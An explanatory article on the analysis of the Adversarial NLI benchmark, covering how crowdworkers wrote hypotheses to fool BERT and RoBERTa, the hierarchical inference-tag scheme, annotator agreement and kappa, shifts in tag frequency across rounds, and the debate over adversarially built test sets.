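# What makes Adversarial NLI examples hard for language models: the analysis by Adina Williams, Tristan Thrush and Douwe Kiela

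## What is Adversarial NLI, and what did the analysis set out to learn?

Adversarial NLI (ANLI) is a dataset of about 169,000 English examples, each a short text paired with a statement about it, which researchers use to train and test language models. The dataset has only about 10,800 different texts, so many examples share one. Crowdworkers, untrained people paid to work online, wrote the statements, trying to find ones that a particular model would misjudge but another person would not. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues described how they built the dataset and showed that the best models of the time did badly on it. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2022), Williams, Thrush and Kiela studied the 3,200 examples in the dataset's development set, the part held out from training for analysis, to find out what kinds of reasoning those examples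 require and which kinds the models lacked.

In natural language inference (NLI), a model is given a passage, called the context, and a statement, called the hypothesis. It must decide whether the context entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the answer is "neutral". The answer treated as correct is called the gold label. ANLI's crowdworkers saw the three options in plainer words, as definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. The examples below are slightly shortened from ANLI's development set. In each, the model that the crowdworker was trying to fool gave the wrong answer.

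| Context, in brief | Hypothesis | Gold label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biker is critically ill after colliding with a lamppost. | The lamppost was stationary. | Entailment | Neutral |
| Karanth, a politician, was the elder brother of a noted novelist. | Karanth has a brother who was a novelist and a politician. | Neutral | Entailment |
| Eduard Schulte was one of the first to warn the Allies of the Holocaust. | Schulte was the only person to warn the Allies. | Contradiction | Neutral |

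Entailment here is looser than in logic. The news report doesn't rule out a moving lamppost, so the label depends on what any reader knows about lampposts. This looseness is part of the task's appeal. Williams and colleagues note that people can do the task without linguistic training, it is easy to score, and many other language tasks can be converted into it. They also quote the logician Richard Montague, who saw entailment as "the basic aim of semantics". On this view, a model that could reliably tell what follows from a text would have a good part of what people mean by understanding it.

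### Why high scores had not settled the matter

Two large datasets dominated work on the task before ANLI. SNLI, from 2015, took its contexts from image captions, so they are very short. MNLI, from 2017, drew on several genres of writing. By 2019, the RoBERTa model had reached about 93% accuracy on SNLI and 91% on MNLI.

Those figures were hard to trust, because models can reach the right label by a shortcut. In both datasets, a crowdworker received a context and a label and wrote a hypothesis to match. People asked to write a contradiction may, for instance, tend to use words like "not" and "never". To test how much such habits reveal the label, Nie and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone. With no context to draw inferences from, it still scored 71.8% on SNLI and 62.0% on MNLI, where guessing would get about a third.

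Adina Williams, the first author of the 2022 analysis, had helped create MNLI. She is a linguist whose doctorate at New York University dealt with how the brain processes syntax and meaning, and she joined Facebook AI Research (FAIR), now part of Meta, in October 2018, according to Meta AI's *Adina Williams*. She was still at Meta in July 2025 (Rogers, Schneider and Webber, *Linguistics and Language Models*). In Stanford's *Podcast episode* (2022), she told the linguist Chris Potts that ANLI grew out of Yixin Nie's internship with her group. Two colleagues there, Jason Weston and Emily Dinan, had already been running contests in which people tried to beat a chatbot, and the group wondered what would happen if they applied the idea to a classification task. Meanwhile, scores on MNLI and on GLUE, a popular set of language tests, were approaching their ceiling. Williams did not believe that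 the models were doing inference the way people do, and she said she was not ready to give up.

### How the crowdworkers fooled the models

Collection began with a target model that crowdworkers would try to fool. A crowdworker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, received a context and a target label and wrote a hypothesis that should carry that label. The model then classified the pair, and the crowdworker saw the probability it gave each of the three labels. If the model's top choice was right, the crowdworker could use the probabilities as a hint and try another hypothesis for the same context and label, up to five times in the first round and ten times in the later ones. Once the model's top choice was wrong, the crowdworker wrote down why the label was correct and why the model might have got it wrong.

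Because the crowdworker's own label could be wrong, two other people checked each example that seemed to fool the model. If both agreed with the crowdworker, the example was kept. If they disagreed with each other, a third person broke the tie. The Karanth example in the table needed a third person because one of the first two checkers had also labeled it an entailment. If two checkers agreed on a different label from the crowdworker's, their label replaced the original and the example could be used only in the training data. If no two people agreed, Nie and colleagues discarded the example. Crowdworkers earned a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled the model and passed the check, and the pay rose as the rounds got harder.

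Nie and colleagues then put nearly all the examples in the training set, including hypotheses that had failed to fool the model and that nobody had checked. The development and test sets contain only examples that the target model got wrong and whose labels other people confirmed. The researchers added the new training data to the old, trained a stronger model on the combined data, and used that model as the target for the next round.

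(Williams and colleagues write that the collection took place on Dynabench, a web platform for this kind of exercise. The original account has Mechanical Turk workers using a different piece of software, ParlAI, and Williams said in the Stanford interview that Dynabench grew out of ANLI, so the earlier description is the one to follow.)

### Three rounds, three target models

The data from the three rounds are called A1, A2 and A3. The first target model, BERT-Large, was the larger version of a language model that Google had released in 2018. For the second and third rounds, Nie and colleagues used several copies of RoBERTa-Large, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT. The copies formed an ensemble and differed only in the random numbers that started their training. Each crowdworker's attempt went to a randomly chosen copy, which made it harder to fool the model by learning the quirks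 of one copy. The training data for these models also included FEVER, a dataset of factual claims paired with evidence.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT-Large | RoBERTa-Large ensemble | RoBERTa-Large ensemble |
| Its training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, A1 | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, A1, A2 |
| Source of contexts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia and other genres |
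| Model errors before checking | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Verified model errors | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Median tries per context | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Development examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The verified error rate is the share of written hypotheses that the model got wrong and that at least two other people confirmed. It more than halved after the first round. Its slight rise in A3 coincides with the addition of contexts from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to articles and an older entailment dataset called RTE. On Wikipedia contexts alone, the rate kept falling, to 6.92%. Nie and colleagues treat the rate as a measure of the model, assuming that the crowdworkers stayed equally good and the contexts equally difficult. The median number of tries supports this interpretation, because it doubled while staying below the old limit of five. The average also rose, from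 3.4 to 6.4, but it is weaker evidence because part of the increase must come from the higher limit on attempts.

Dividing the verified rates by the unverified ones shows that other readers confirmed the labels of about 62% of the hypotheses that seemed to fool the model in round 1. As the models improved, that share fell to about half in rounds 2 and 3. Without this check, the later development sets would have included many examples on which the model's answer was at least arguable.

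A target model scores low on its own round because of how the examples were selected. BERT-Large gets every example in the A1 test set wrong, since only examples it had misclassified were included. The ensembles score 19.3% on A2 and 20.4% on A3, above zero only because an example that fools one copy may not fool the others. Both scores are well below the 33% expected from guessing, so Nie and colleagues conclude that the crowdworkers had found weaknesses of RoBERTa in general. Two versions of RoBERTa that were not used in the second round, because they had not been trained on A1, scored only 25.4% and 24.2% on A2, which also supports this conclusion.

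Training on a round's data recovered some of the lost accuracy. Adding the A2 training examples raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the A2 test set from 19.3% to 44.3%. The crowdworkers then found new ways to fool the improved model, and even a RoBERTa model whose training data included all three rounds reached only 44.4% on A3.

The procedure did not remove all shortcuts, either. A RoBERTa model trained only on the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI did no better than chance on ANLI, so the old cues had stopped working. But when its training also included ANLI's hypotheses, still without contexts, it scored 49.7% on A1, 46.3% on A2 and 42.8% on A3. Its scores on A2 and A3 were within three points of those of the same model given the contexts. Nie and colleagues tested whether poor training data might explain this by training RoBERTa on ANLI alone. It scored about 86% on MNLI, as well as BERT did after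 training on nearly six times as many examples from SNLI and MNLI, so the data were evidently good enough to learn the task from. They concluded that the A2 and A3 test sets are very hard. The small gap also means that in 2019 a model's correct answers on those rounds were weak evidence that it had used the context at all.

### From a low score to a diagnosis

A model's score of 44.4% on A3 shows that it fails often, but not what it fails at. Even a single failure can be hard to interpret, as an example from A2 shows. The context describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that remade a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 years old and 15 years old. The target model called this a contradiction, but the gold label is entailment. To reach that label, a reader has to notice that the title belongs to two films, know that the year of writing is 2019,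 subtract each film's release year from it, and see that "both ... and" plays on the shared name. A model could fail at any of these steps, and its wrong answer would not show which one.

The crowdworkers' explanations are of limited help. One worker wrote that somebody "laid waste to" a journalist whom the context describes as assassinated, and guessed that the model did not know the phrase. That may be right, but the worker could see nothing of how the model worked except three probabilities.

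Nie and colleagues had begun a more systematic analysis. They labelled 500 development examples from each round with six broad types of inference, such as numerical reasoning or working out what a pronoun refers to, and counted how often each type occurred. A type may be common only because it is easy for crowdworkers to write, so these counts don't show which types are hard for models, and the 2019 paper doesn't report model scores by type.

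Williams and colleagues argue that progress requires measuring which phenomena cause models' failures, as well as listing the failures. They extended the labelling to all 3,200 development examples, using a much finer scheme of 40 types, and tested eight models on them. One model represented each round's target model, and the other five were newer or more fully trained. They wanted to know which types were most common, which were most difficult, and which models did best on each. In the Stanford interview, Williams described the aim as a return to "zoomed-in questions about NLI", the kind that researchers had asked about earlier, smaller datasets but had since stopped asking.

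Williams and colleagues also treated changes in the mix of inferences from one development set to the next as indirect evidence of what each target model had learned. For instance, if the first target model often gets examples about numbers wrong, A1 will contain many of them. The next model will train on these examples and presumably improve, so crowdworkers who try the same trick in round 2 will succeed less often, and A2 should contain fewer examples about numbers. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning assumes a model does not lose old skills as it learns new ones. It also requires the contexts to stay comparable across rounds, which they did not in A3.

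Williams and Douwe Kiela had helped to build ANLI, so they knew the data well but also had an obvious interest in its being a worthwhile test. Tristan Thrush was not an author of the original paper. The three published their labels for every example, which means readers do not have to rely on their judgement alone. Anyone can also score a later model against the same types, because the labels describe what a person needs to reach the right answer rather than what any one model did.

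## How were the examples tagged, and how far can the tags be trusted?

The *Toolbox Murders* example takes several steps to solve, and Williams and colleagues' scheme has a tag for each. Knowing that the year of writing is 2019 comes under REASONING-FACTS, and working out the films' ages comes under NUMERICAL-CARDINAL-AGE. Reading "both ... and" correctly comes under BASIC-COORDINATION, and seeing the play on the shared title comes under TRICKY-WORDPLAY. An example can have any number of tags, so this one counts towards a model's results on all four kinds of inference.

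### Forty tags in a hierarchy

The first part of each name is the top-level tag, and the parts after it narrow it down, to at most four levels. The top level comes from the six types Nie and colleagues used, two of which, "standard" and "lexical" inferences, now fall under BASIC. For the finer levels, three researchers separately read examples from A1, then compared and merged their categories. The subtags are therefore based on Wikipedia text, which makes up only part of A3.

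The tags form a hierarchy, so researchers can choose the level of detail that suits their question. A short list of tags would have been easier to apply but would have grouped different skills together, while a very long list would have left too few examples under each tag for researchers to learn much about a model.

| Top-level tag | What it covers | Main subtags | Short example |
|---|---|---|---|
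| NUMERICAL | Numbers, dates and ages | CARDINAL, ORDINAL, COUNTING, NOMINAL (numbers as names) | The context names an institute's two founders, so two men founded it. |
| BASIC | Word meanings and simple logic | LEXICAL, NEGATION, COORDINATION, COMPARATIVES & SUPERLATIVES, IMPLICATIONS, IDIOMS | If X is faster than Y, then Y is slower than X. |
| REFERENCE | Who or what an expression refers to | COREFERENCE, NAMES, FAMILY | "Guty" is Sammy Gutierrez. |
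| TRICKY | Word order, unstated implications and language games | SYNTACTIC, PRAGMATIC, EXHAUSTIFICATION, WORDPLAY | Something "mostly positive" was partly negative. |
| REASONING | Knowledge or judgement from outside the text | FACTS, PLAUSIBILITY, CONTAINMENT | A film released on 5 October came out in the month of Halloween. |
| IMPERFECTIONS | Flaws in the example itself | ERROR, AMBIGUITY, SPELLING | The gold label for "limbo is a type of dance" is neutral, and the expert disagreed. |

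PLAUSIBILITY has subtags for events that the expert annotator found likely, unlikely or debatable. It is debatable, for instance, whether a comic science fiction film is "humorous". The paper lists the TRANSLATION subtag, which marks foreign-language content, under TRICKY in its outline of the scheme but under IMPERFECTIONS in its counts.

EXHAUSTIFICATION is the only tag that Williams and colleagues describe as wholly new. It applies when someone assumes that the items listed in a text are the only ones. In one example, the context says that linguistics involves the analysis of language form, language meaning and language in context. The crowdworker left out the third item and wrote the hypothesis that form and meaning are the only aspects of language that linguistics is concerned with, and the gold label is contradiction.

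The word "only" often marks such examples, but not always. In another context, William Faulkner is named as the author of the novel *The Sound and the Fury*, and the hypothesis is that the rapper Two Chainz wrote it. Strictly speaking, the novel could have had two authors, but readers rule this out because they expect someone who names a book's author to name all of them. In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice described such expectations as part of how people cooperate in conversation.

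### A tag marks what a reader needs

The expert annotator gave an example a tag only if a person would need that kind of inference to reach the gold label. In the Eduard Schulte example, the context calls Schulte "one of the first to warn the Allies" and the hypothesis calls him the only person to do so. Its two tags are NUMERICAL-ORDINAL, presumably for "first", which places Schulte in an order of people, and TRICKY-PRAGMATIC, for the implication that others warned the Allies too, since "one of the first" would be an odd description of somebody who acted alone. The context also gives Schulte's full dates of birth and death, but the example has no tag for dates because a reader can reach the label without them.

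The annotation guidelines explain a second example in more detail. The context describes Sean Patrick Hannity as a talk show host, author and conservative political commentator, and the hypothesis says that Hannity has dated a liberal. This pair has three tags:

- BASIC-LEXICAL, because the reader has to relate "conservative" to "liberal".
- REFERENCE-COREFERENCE, because the reader has to connect "Hannity" with the full name.
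- REASONING-UNLIKELY, because a conservative commentator probably wouldn't date a liberal, though it is certainly possible.

Many other schemes record whether a phenomenon is present, which a program or an untrained person can often determine. A program can find every number in a Wikipedia biography, but almost every biography would then count as numerical. Deciding whether any of those numbers matters to the hypothesis is much harder to automate. Williams and colleagues dropped an earlier scheme's tag for words that the two texts share, because a computer could count them and expert time was scarce.

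Their rule brings the tags closer to the reasons an example is hard, but it also makes the annotator decide what a reader needs. Both examples show how uncertain that can be. The sentence about warning the Allies begins with "He", so a reader has to work out that "he" is Schulte, yet the example has no COREFERENCE tag. With Hannity, a reader could answer "neutral" without considering how likely the relationship was, by noticing that there is nothing in the context about who he has dated. The scheme has no tag for noticing that information is missing.

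### One expert and a partial check

One expert annotator, who had devised the tagging scheme and had a decade of training in linguistics, spent several hundred hours tagging all 3,200 examples. The paper doesn't name this person. Because one person's habits could have shaped every tag, Williams and colleagues had a second expert, with five years of linguistic training, retag 300 of the examples, 100 from each development set.

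The main annotator went through the guidelines with the second annotator, who then practised on 20 training examples from round 1 and 20 from round 3. After each set, the two discussed their differences until they agreed. Tagging the 300 examples took the second annotator about 35 hours, or seven minutes per example. At that pace, tagging the whole development set a second time would have taken more than 370 hours.

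For each tag, the two annotators agreed on an example if both gave it the tag or both left it off. On average they agreed 72% of the time on top-level tags and 91% on lower-level ones. Williams and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, which they say is what chance would produce, and conclude that the main annotator is "not very idiosyncratic". (The 2020 preprint gives 92% for top-level tags and 75% for lower-level ones, but the detailed figures in the 2022 paper support the later order.)

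Other figures in the paper show less agreement between the annotators. Leaving out IMPERFECTIONS, the main annotator gave an average of 2.25 tags per example and the second gave 3.02, but only 1.20 were the same. So nearly half of the main annotator's tags, and about three fifths of the second's, had no match. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and ignores cases where both annotators left a tag off, averaged about 0.6 for top-level tags and 0.44 across all tags. Williams and colleagues say that F1 is usually more useful than percentage agreement when some tags are much more common than others.

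### How much agreement would chance produce?

The two experts agreed more often on the narrow tags than on the broad ones because most narrow tags are rare, and they count as agreeing when both leave a tag off an example. For instance, the second annotator used NUMERICAL-CARDINAL-NOMINAL-DATES 14 times and the main annotator never used it, yet their agreement on it is 95.3% because both left it off all the other examples.

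If two annotators each tossed a fair coin for every tag, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, distinguishes this from a second meaning of chance, in which each observer uses a category at their own usual rate but picks the cases at random. If two annotators each gave a tag to a random 5% of examples, both would leave it off 90.25% of examples and both would give it to 0.25%, so they would agree on 90.5% without any shared understanding of the tag.

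Cohen's kappa corrects for chance in this second sense:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The 2022 paper doesn't report kappa, but it gives each tag's percentage agreement and how often each annotator used the tag, which is enough to calculate kappa. The main annotator gave REASONING to 176 of the 300 examples (58.7%) and the second gave it to 226 (75.3%). By chance, both would give the tag to 44.2% of examples and both would leave it off 10.2%, so they would agree on about 54%. They actually agreed on 59.1%, so kappa is only about 0.1.

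The last two columns below are calculated in the same way from the paper's figures.

| Tag | Uses by main annotator | Uses by second annotator | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUMERICAL | 94 | 112 | 88.6% | 55% | 0.75 |
| BASIC | 122 | 128 | 69.2% | 51% | 0.37 |
| REFERENCE | 88 | 136 | 64.5% | 52% | 0.26 |
| TRICKY | 89 | 105 | 64.5% | 56% | 0.19 |
| REASONING | 176 | 226 | 59.1% | 54% | 0.10 |
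| *Subtags* | | | | | |
| NEGATION | 34 | 33 | 94.3% | 80% | 0.71 |
| EXHAUSTIFICATION | 22 | 14 | 94.6% | 89% | 0.52 |
| PLAUSIBILITY | 104 | 70 | 71.2% | 58% | 0.31 |
| COREFERENCE | 72 | 109 | 66.2% | 57% | 0.21 |
| FACTS | 61 | 174 | 54.8% | 45% | 0.17 |
| SYNTACTIC | 33 | 12 | 88.2% | 86% | 0.16 |
| PRAGMATIC (listed as PRESUPPOSITION) | 19 | 66 | 74.9% | 74% | 0.02 |

The second annotator applied the NUMERICAL tag to about 91% of the examples that the main annotator had given it, and to about 13% of the rest. For REASONING, the figures are about 80% and 70%, so knowing the main annotator's decision helps very little in predicting the second's.

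Chance agreement averages about 87% across all the lower-level tags, which makes the reported 91% much less impressive. The top-level kappas in the table average 0.33. In the preprint, Williams and colleagues reported 0.34 for the top level and 0.29 for the lower levels, and noted that values between 0.2 and 0.4 are commonly considered "fair" agreement.

*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* notes that kappa has critics. Kappa can be misleadingly low for rare tags, where a few examples change the result. In the preprint, the two experts agreed 98.99% of the time on a tag for classical logic, yet its kappa was nearly zero. But rarity can't explain the weak results for common tags such as FACTS, where agreement was 54.8%, which is poor even against the 50% expected from coin flips.

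### Why did the two experts disagree?

Williams and colleagues reply that the task is partly subjective, because annotators have to tag what they believe a person would use to reach the label, and are likely to overlook different things. They suspect that FACTS lowered agreement on REASONING in particular. They add that both levels of tags had higher percentage agreement than untrained people reach when choosing NLI labels. That comparison favours the tags, because chance agreement is lower for NLI labels, at only a third when the three labels are equally common.

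The numbers for FACTS fit the authors' explanation. The main annotator gave the tag to 61 examples, or 20% of the sample. The second annotator gave it to about 50 of those and more than 120 others, for a total of 58% of the sample. The second annotator seems to have had a much lower threshold for saying that a reader needs outside knowledge.

The main annotator tagged 33 examples SYNTACTIC and the second tagged 12, but only about five examples received the tag from both. The disagreement therefore can't be explained by one annotator applying the tag more readily. The overlap for PRAGMATIC was also about five examples, when chance would produce four. For both tags, the experts mostly found the supposed phenomenon in different examples.

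Later research suggests that some of this disagreement comes from real differences in how people reason. In *LiTEx* (2025), Pingjun Hong, Beiduo Chen and colleagues sorted people's explanations for 1,002 SNLI items into eight kinds of reasoning. Each item had three explanations of the same label, and in 61.2% of the items those explanations used more than one kind. This is a problem for a rule about what "a person" needs, because people can reach the same answer through different reasoning.

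Taggers agree much better when they can read somebody's reasoning. In *LiTEx*, two trained people who sorted written explanations reached a kappa of 0.862. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, did the same for explanations of two sets of MNLI items and got 0.828 and 0.792. The task was easier than tagging ANLI, since each explanation received one of eight categories, whereas an ANLI example could receive several of 40 tags. Still, the gap in agreement suggests that the ANLI experts had more trouble imagining a reader's reasoning than naming it. Researchers could test this by tagging the explanations that ANLI's crowdworkers wrote.

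Annotators also have consistent individual habits. Hong and colleagues compared four people who had labelled and explained the same 115 items. One relied on general knowledge of how the world works in 54% of explanations, and another in only 16%. ANLI's two experts differed about as much over the FACTS tag.

The second expert didn't tag 2,900 of the development examples, so their tags rest on the main annotator's judgement alone. If that person applied the same standards throughout, a change in how common a tag is from one round to the next can be real even where kappa is low. The absolute share of examples that need FACTS is much less certain, and so is a model's score on SYNTACTIC or PRAGMATIC examples, because another expert would have put different examples in those groups. Results for NUMERICAL and NEGATION are much less likely to depend on who did the tagging.

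## Which kinds of inference did people use to fool the models?

Most of the examples that fooled a target model require REASONING, which means knowledge or judgement from outside the text. The main annotator gave this tag to 61.8% of the development set. BASIC inferences, about word meanings and simple logic, came second at 41.5%. The columns below add up to more than 100% because an example can have several tags.

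| Share of examples with each tag | A1 | A2 | A3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REASONING | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% | 61.8% |
| BASIC | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 41.5% |
| NUMERICAL | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% | 32.4% |
| TRICKY | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% | 27.9% |
| REFERENCE | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| IMPERFECTIONS | 12.4% | 13.5% | 16.1% | 14.1% |

(In their text, Williams and colleagues rank NUMERICAL and TRICKY above BASIC, but their own figures put BASIC second.)

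In the first round, A1, two in five examples depended on a number, usually a date. For example, one context gives the cricketer John Barnard's dates as 1794 to 1878, and the hypothesis that he died before his fifth birthday fooled BERT. By the last round, A3, the share of these NUMERICAL examples had halved, and several other kinds of inference had become more common.

| Subtag | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
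| DATES | 27.4% | 24.3% | 7.1% |
| NAMES | 12.5% | 11.2% | 1.9% |
| SYNTACTIC | 14.5% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| CONTAINMENT | 11.0% | 10.3% | 5.3% |
| LEXICAL | 16.0% | 20.2% | 26.4% |
| COREFERENCE | 15.8% | 22.7% | 25.5% |
| FACTS | 19.6% | 25.6% | 26.5% |
| NEGATION | 5.6% | 9.8% | 15.8% |
| DEBATABLE | 3.1% | 6.5% | 10.8% |
| WORDPLAY | 2.0% | 5.7% | 5.5% |

The later examples often depend on following a short story. In one from A3, a tutor, Tim, has a difficult student, cannot "get through to him" and gives up. The hypothesis is that Tim gave up on "her", which contradicts the context, but the model labelled it an entailment. In another, Joey stirs a herb into hot tap water as pretend tea for his mother. He is shocked when she drinks it and tells him the herb is chamomile. The hypothesis is that Joey knew how to make chamomile tea. The model labelled this an entailment too, although his surprise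 shows that he didn't.

Some tags are more common with particular answers. The development set has almost equal numbers of entailments, contradictions and neutral examples, yet about half of REASONING examples are neutral. The paper's figures imply that about 91% of neutral examples have a REASONING tag, compared with 51% of entailments and 43% of contradictions. This may be partly because the scheme has no tag for missing information, which leaves the annotator to record how plausible the hypothesis is. So REASONING may be the most common tag partly because a third of the examples are neutral. Only about a fifth of NUMERICAL examples are neutral, perhaps because a date or a sum is usually either right or wrong.

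### Did the models get better with numbers?

Williams and colleagues suggest that NUMERICAL examples declined because training on A1 "possibly" improved the second model's handling of numbers, so numerical reasoning fooled it less often.

Another possible explanation is the source of the contexts, since it's hard to write a hypothesis about numbers when the context has none. A1 and A2 use only Wikipedia, and their contexts are mostly the opening lines of articles, which are full of dates. In A3, 1,000 of the 1,200 development examples come from other kinds of text. The NUMERICAL tag applies to 39.7% of the Wikipedia examples but only 17.2% of those from news, 10.5% of those from how-to articles and 3.5% of those from fiction.

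The two explanations make different predictions about the 200 Wikipedia examples in A3. If the models had become especially good with numbers, NUMERICAL examples should be less common there too. The paper doesn't report this figure, but it can be calculated if the paper's Wikipedia group consists of A1, A2 and those 200 examples, 2,200 in all:

- 39.7% of 2,200 is about 873 NUMERICAL examples.
- A1 has 408 of them and A2 has 385, which leaves about 80 for A3.
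- 80 out of 200 is 40%.

The assumption about the group seems safe. If the group contained only the 200 examples from A3, every percentage would be a multiple of 0.5, and 39.7% is not. The same calculation works for the other top-level tags.

| | A1 | A2 | A3, Wikipedia only (calculated) | A3, all genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUMERICAL | 40.8% | 38.5% | about 40% | 20.3% |
| BASIC | 31.4% | 41.2% | about 42% | 50.2% |
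| REASONING | 58.4% | 62.7% | about 73% | 63.9% |
| REFERENCE | 24.5% | 29.4% | about 33% | 27.5% |
| TRICKY | 29.5% | 29.1% | about 26% | 25.6% |

On Wikipedia contexts, there is no visible fall in NUMERICAL examples across the three rounds. The 40% figure comes from only 200 examples, so it could be off by about seven points either way, and a modest fall is still possible. An exact count would require the tags that Williams and colleagues released.

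The 2.3-point change from A1 to A2 doesn't support the first explanation either, because two random samples of 1,000 would differ by at least that much about three times in ten even if nothing had changed. Nie and colleagues found a larger fall, from 38% to 32%, in their smaller tagged sample, but most of it disappeared once all the examples had tags.

Williams and colleagues mention genre. They note that Wikipedia articles often begin with numbers, and they attribute the sharp drop in NAMES in A3 to the new sources. In the 2020 preprint, they also wrote that the type of text "likely has a large impact on how we should understand our results", but they left that remark out of the 2022 discussion of genre.

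Other changes are harder to attribute to genre. A1 and A2 both took their contexts from Wikipedia in the same way, yet BASIC rose by almost ten points between them, more than four times the standard error of the difference. COREFERENCE, FACTS and NEGATION also rose by more than chance would easily explain, while SYNTACTIC, which covers changes in word order and sentence structure, fell by almost half. People evidently fooled the second model in somewhat different ways from the first.

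Even so, training on A1 may not be the cause. The second target model also differed from the first in its design and its other training data, and crowdworkers had more attempts at each context. Any of these could have changed which tricks succeeded.

The calculated column also shows how the new genres affected the round 3 results. BASIC hardly changed on Wikipedia after A2, so its further rise to 50.2% came from the new genres. REASONING rose by about ten points on Wikipedia, but the overall rate doesn't show this increase because rates were lower in most of the other genres.

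### Why a common trick need not be an effective one

The development set contains only successful attempts, so the number of examples of each type doesn't show how often that type fooled the model. Suppose crowdworkers wrote 400 hypotheses about numbers and 50 puns, and 40 of the number hypotheses and 20 of the puns fooled the model. The set would then contain twice as many number examples as puns, even though a pun was four times as likely to work.

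These are shares of a shrinking total. On Wikipedia contexts, the verified error rate fell by more than half between rounds 1 and 3. If the development sets are typical of all the verified errors, multiplying each round's error rate by its tag frequencies gives a rough estimate of what share of all attempts fooled the model with each kind of inference.

| Verified errors per 100 hypotheses written, Wikipedia contexts (calculated) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
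|---|---|---|---|
| Involving NUMERICAL | 7.5 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Involving BASIC | 5.8 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

Number tricks produced far fewer errors in round 3 than in round 1. The models may have improved with numbers, or crowdworkers may have tried number tricks less often. NUMERICAL kept its share of the errors because the total fell just as fast. BASIC errors fell more slowly than the total, so their growing share doesn't show that the models got worse at that kind of inference.

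Researchers would need tags on the failed attempts to distinguish how often people tried each kind of inference from how often it fooled the models. ANLI's training set contains many of these attempts, so an expert could tag a sample and compare it with the successes from the same round.

### Does collecting data this way produce a fair test?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that adversarial test sets only guarantee that current models will do badly, and that this "ultimately only obscures the abilities that we want our benchmarks to measure". They agree that the standard tests had stopped working, because unreliable and biased systems scored so highly that better ones had little room to stand out. But they would prefer better-designed datasets with more examples, more reliable labels and better handling of social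 bias. Samuel Bowman was disagreeing with Adina Williams, who had worked with him on MNLI, one of the earlier tests.

NUMERICAL examples make up 40.8% of A1 because of the contexts, the first target model and the habits of the crowdworkers. There is no reason to think that people need numbers for the same share of the inferences they make when reading. An overall score on A1 therefore weights each skill by how often it happens to appear in the examples, rather than by a deliberate choice.

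A related worry is that crowdworkers will settle on a few odd tricks and make the data less varied. Williams and Kiela joined two other researchers to test this over a much longer contest than ANLI. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds of collection on just ten passages from old books. They compared three methods, with 550 hypotheses per round for each:

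- Crowdworkers wrote hypotheses without seeing any model's answers.
- Crowdworkers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout.
- Crowdworkers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round.

The researchers then trained models on each set of data and tested them on about 980 examples that experts had written without interacting with a model. The labels were "entailed" and "not entailed". Ordinary collection gave the best results for the first four rounds, but after 20 rounds the model trained on data from the third method made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its best accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. The hypotheses written against the retrained model were also longer and more varied, and their labels were harder to guess without the passage.

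This experiment provides cleaner evidence than ANLI that people change their tricks as a model learns, because the passages stayed the same and changes in genre could not affect the results. Over the rounds, crowdworkers fooled the retrained model less and less often, while their success against the unchanged one stayed roughly level. Their sentences also became more complex, but only against the retrained model.

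Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. On two outside test sets, including part of MNLI, all three methods produced similar accuracy, and none did noticeably better than the starting model. Wallace and colleagues also cite an earlier study of question answering, by Kaushik and others, in which a single round of adversarial training data helped only on adversarial tests. ANLI had three rounds, fewer than it took for adversarial data to give better results in Wallace and colleagues' experiment, but its rounds were far larger, so the comparison is loose.

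These results address the worry about variety better than they address Bowman and Dahl's argument, which was about tests. They show that adversarial examples can be good training material, but Wallace and colleagues evaluated their own models mainly on a test set that nobody had written to fool a model.

Phang, Chen, Bowman and a colleague (2021) studied the tests themselves in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Most of their experiments used filtering, a way to make a test hard that takes fewer resources. They took four existing datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, and removed the examples that simple classifiers could reliably get right using a given model's internal representation of the text. They did this with 18 different models and compared the results.

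Stronger filters made the tests harder for every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also changed with the filter, and nearly every model dropped several places when the filter was a model of its own kind. Human labellers had also agreed less often on the examples that remained. A low score could therefore mean that the examples were difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

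The last finding applies less to ANLI, because other people had confirmed the development set's labels. The main annotator disagreed with the gold label in only 2.6% of examples. But the share of examples tagged AMBIGUITY, meaning that more than one label was defensible, rose from 2.8% in A1 to 7.6% in A3.

Phang and colleagues also tested models on ANLI after training them only on SNLI and MNLI. On A2 and A3, most models did about as well as guessing, and only the largest versions of the newer DeBERTa model did better. So the examples were hard for models in general. RoBERTa-Large, the kind of model that crowdworkers had been trying to fool, did much worse than guessing, which suggests that the way the examples were collected put it at a particular disadvantage. Phang and colleagues don't draw a strong conclusion about adversarial collection, because the datasets they could test had used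 too few different target models.

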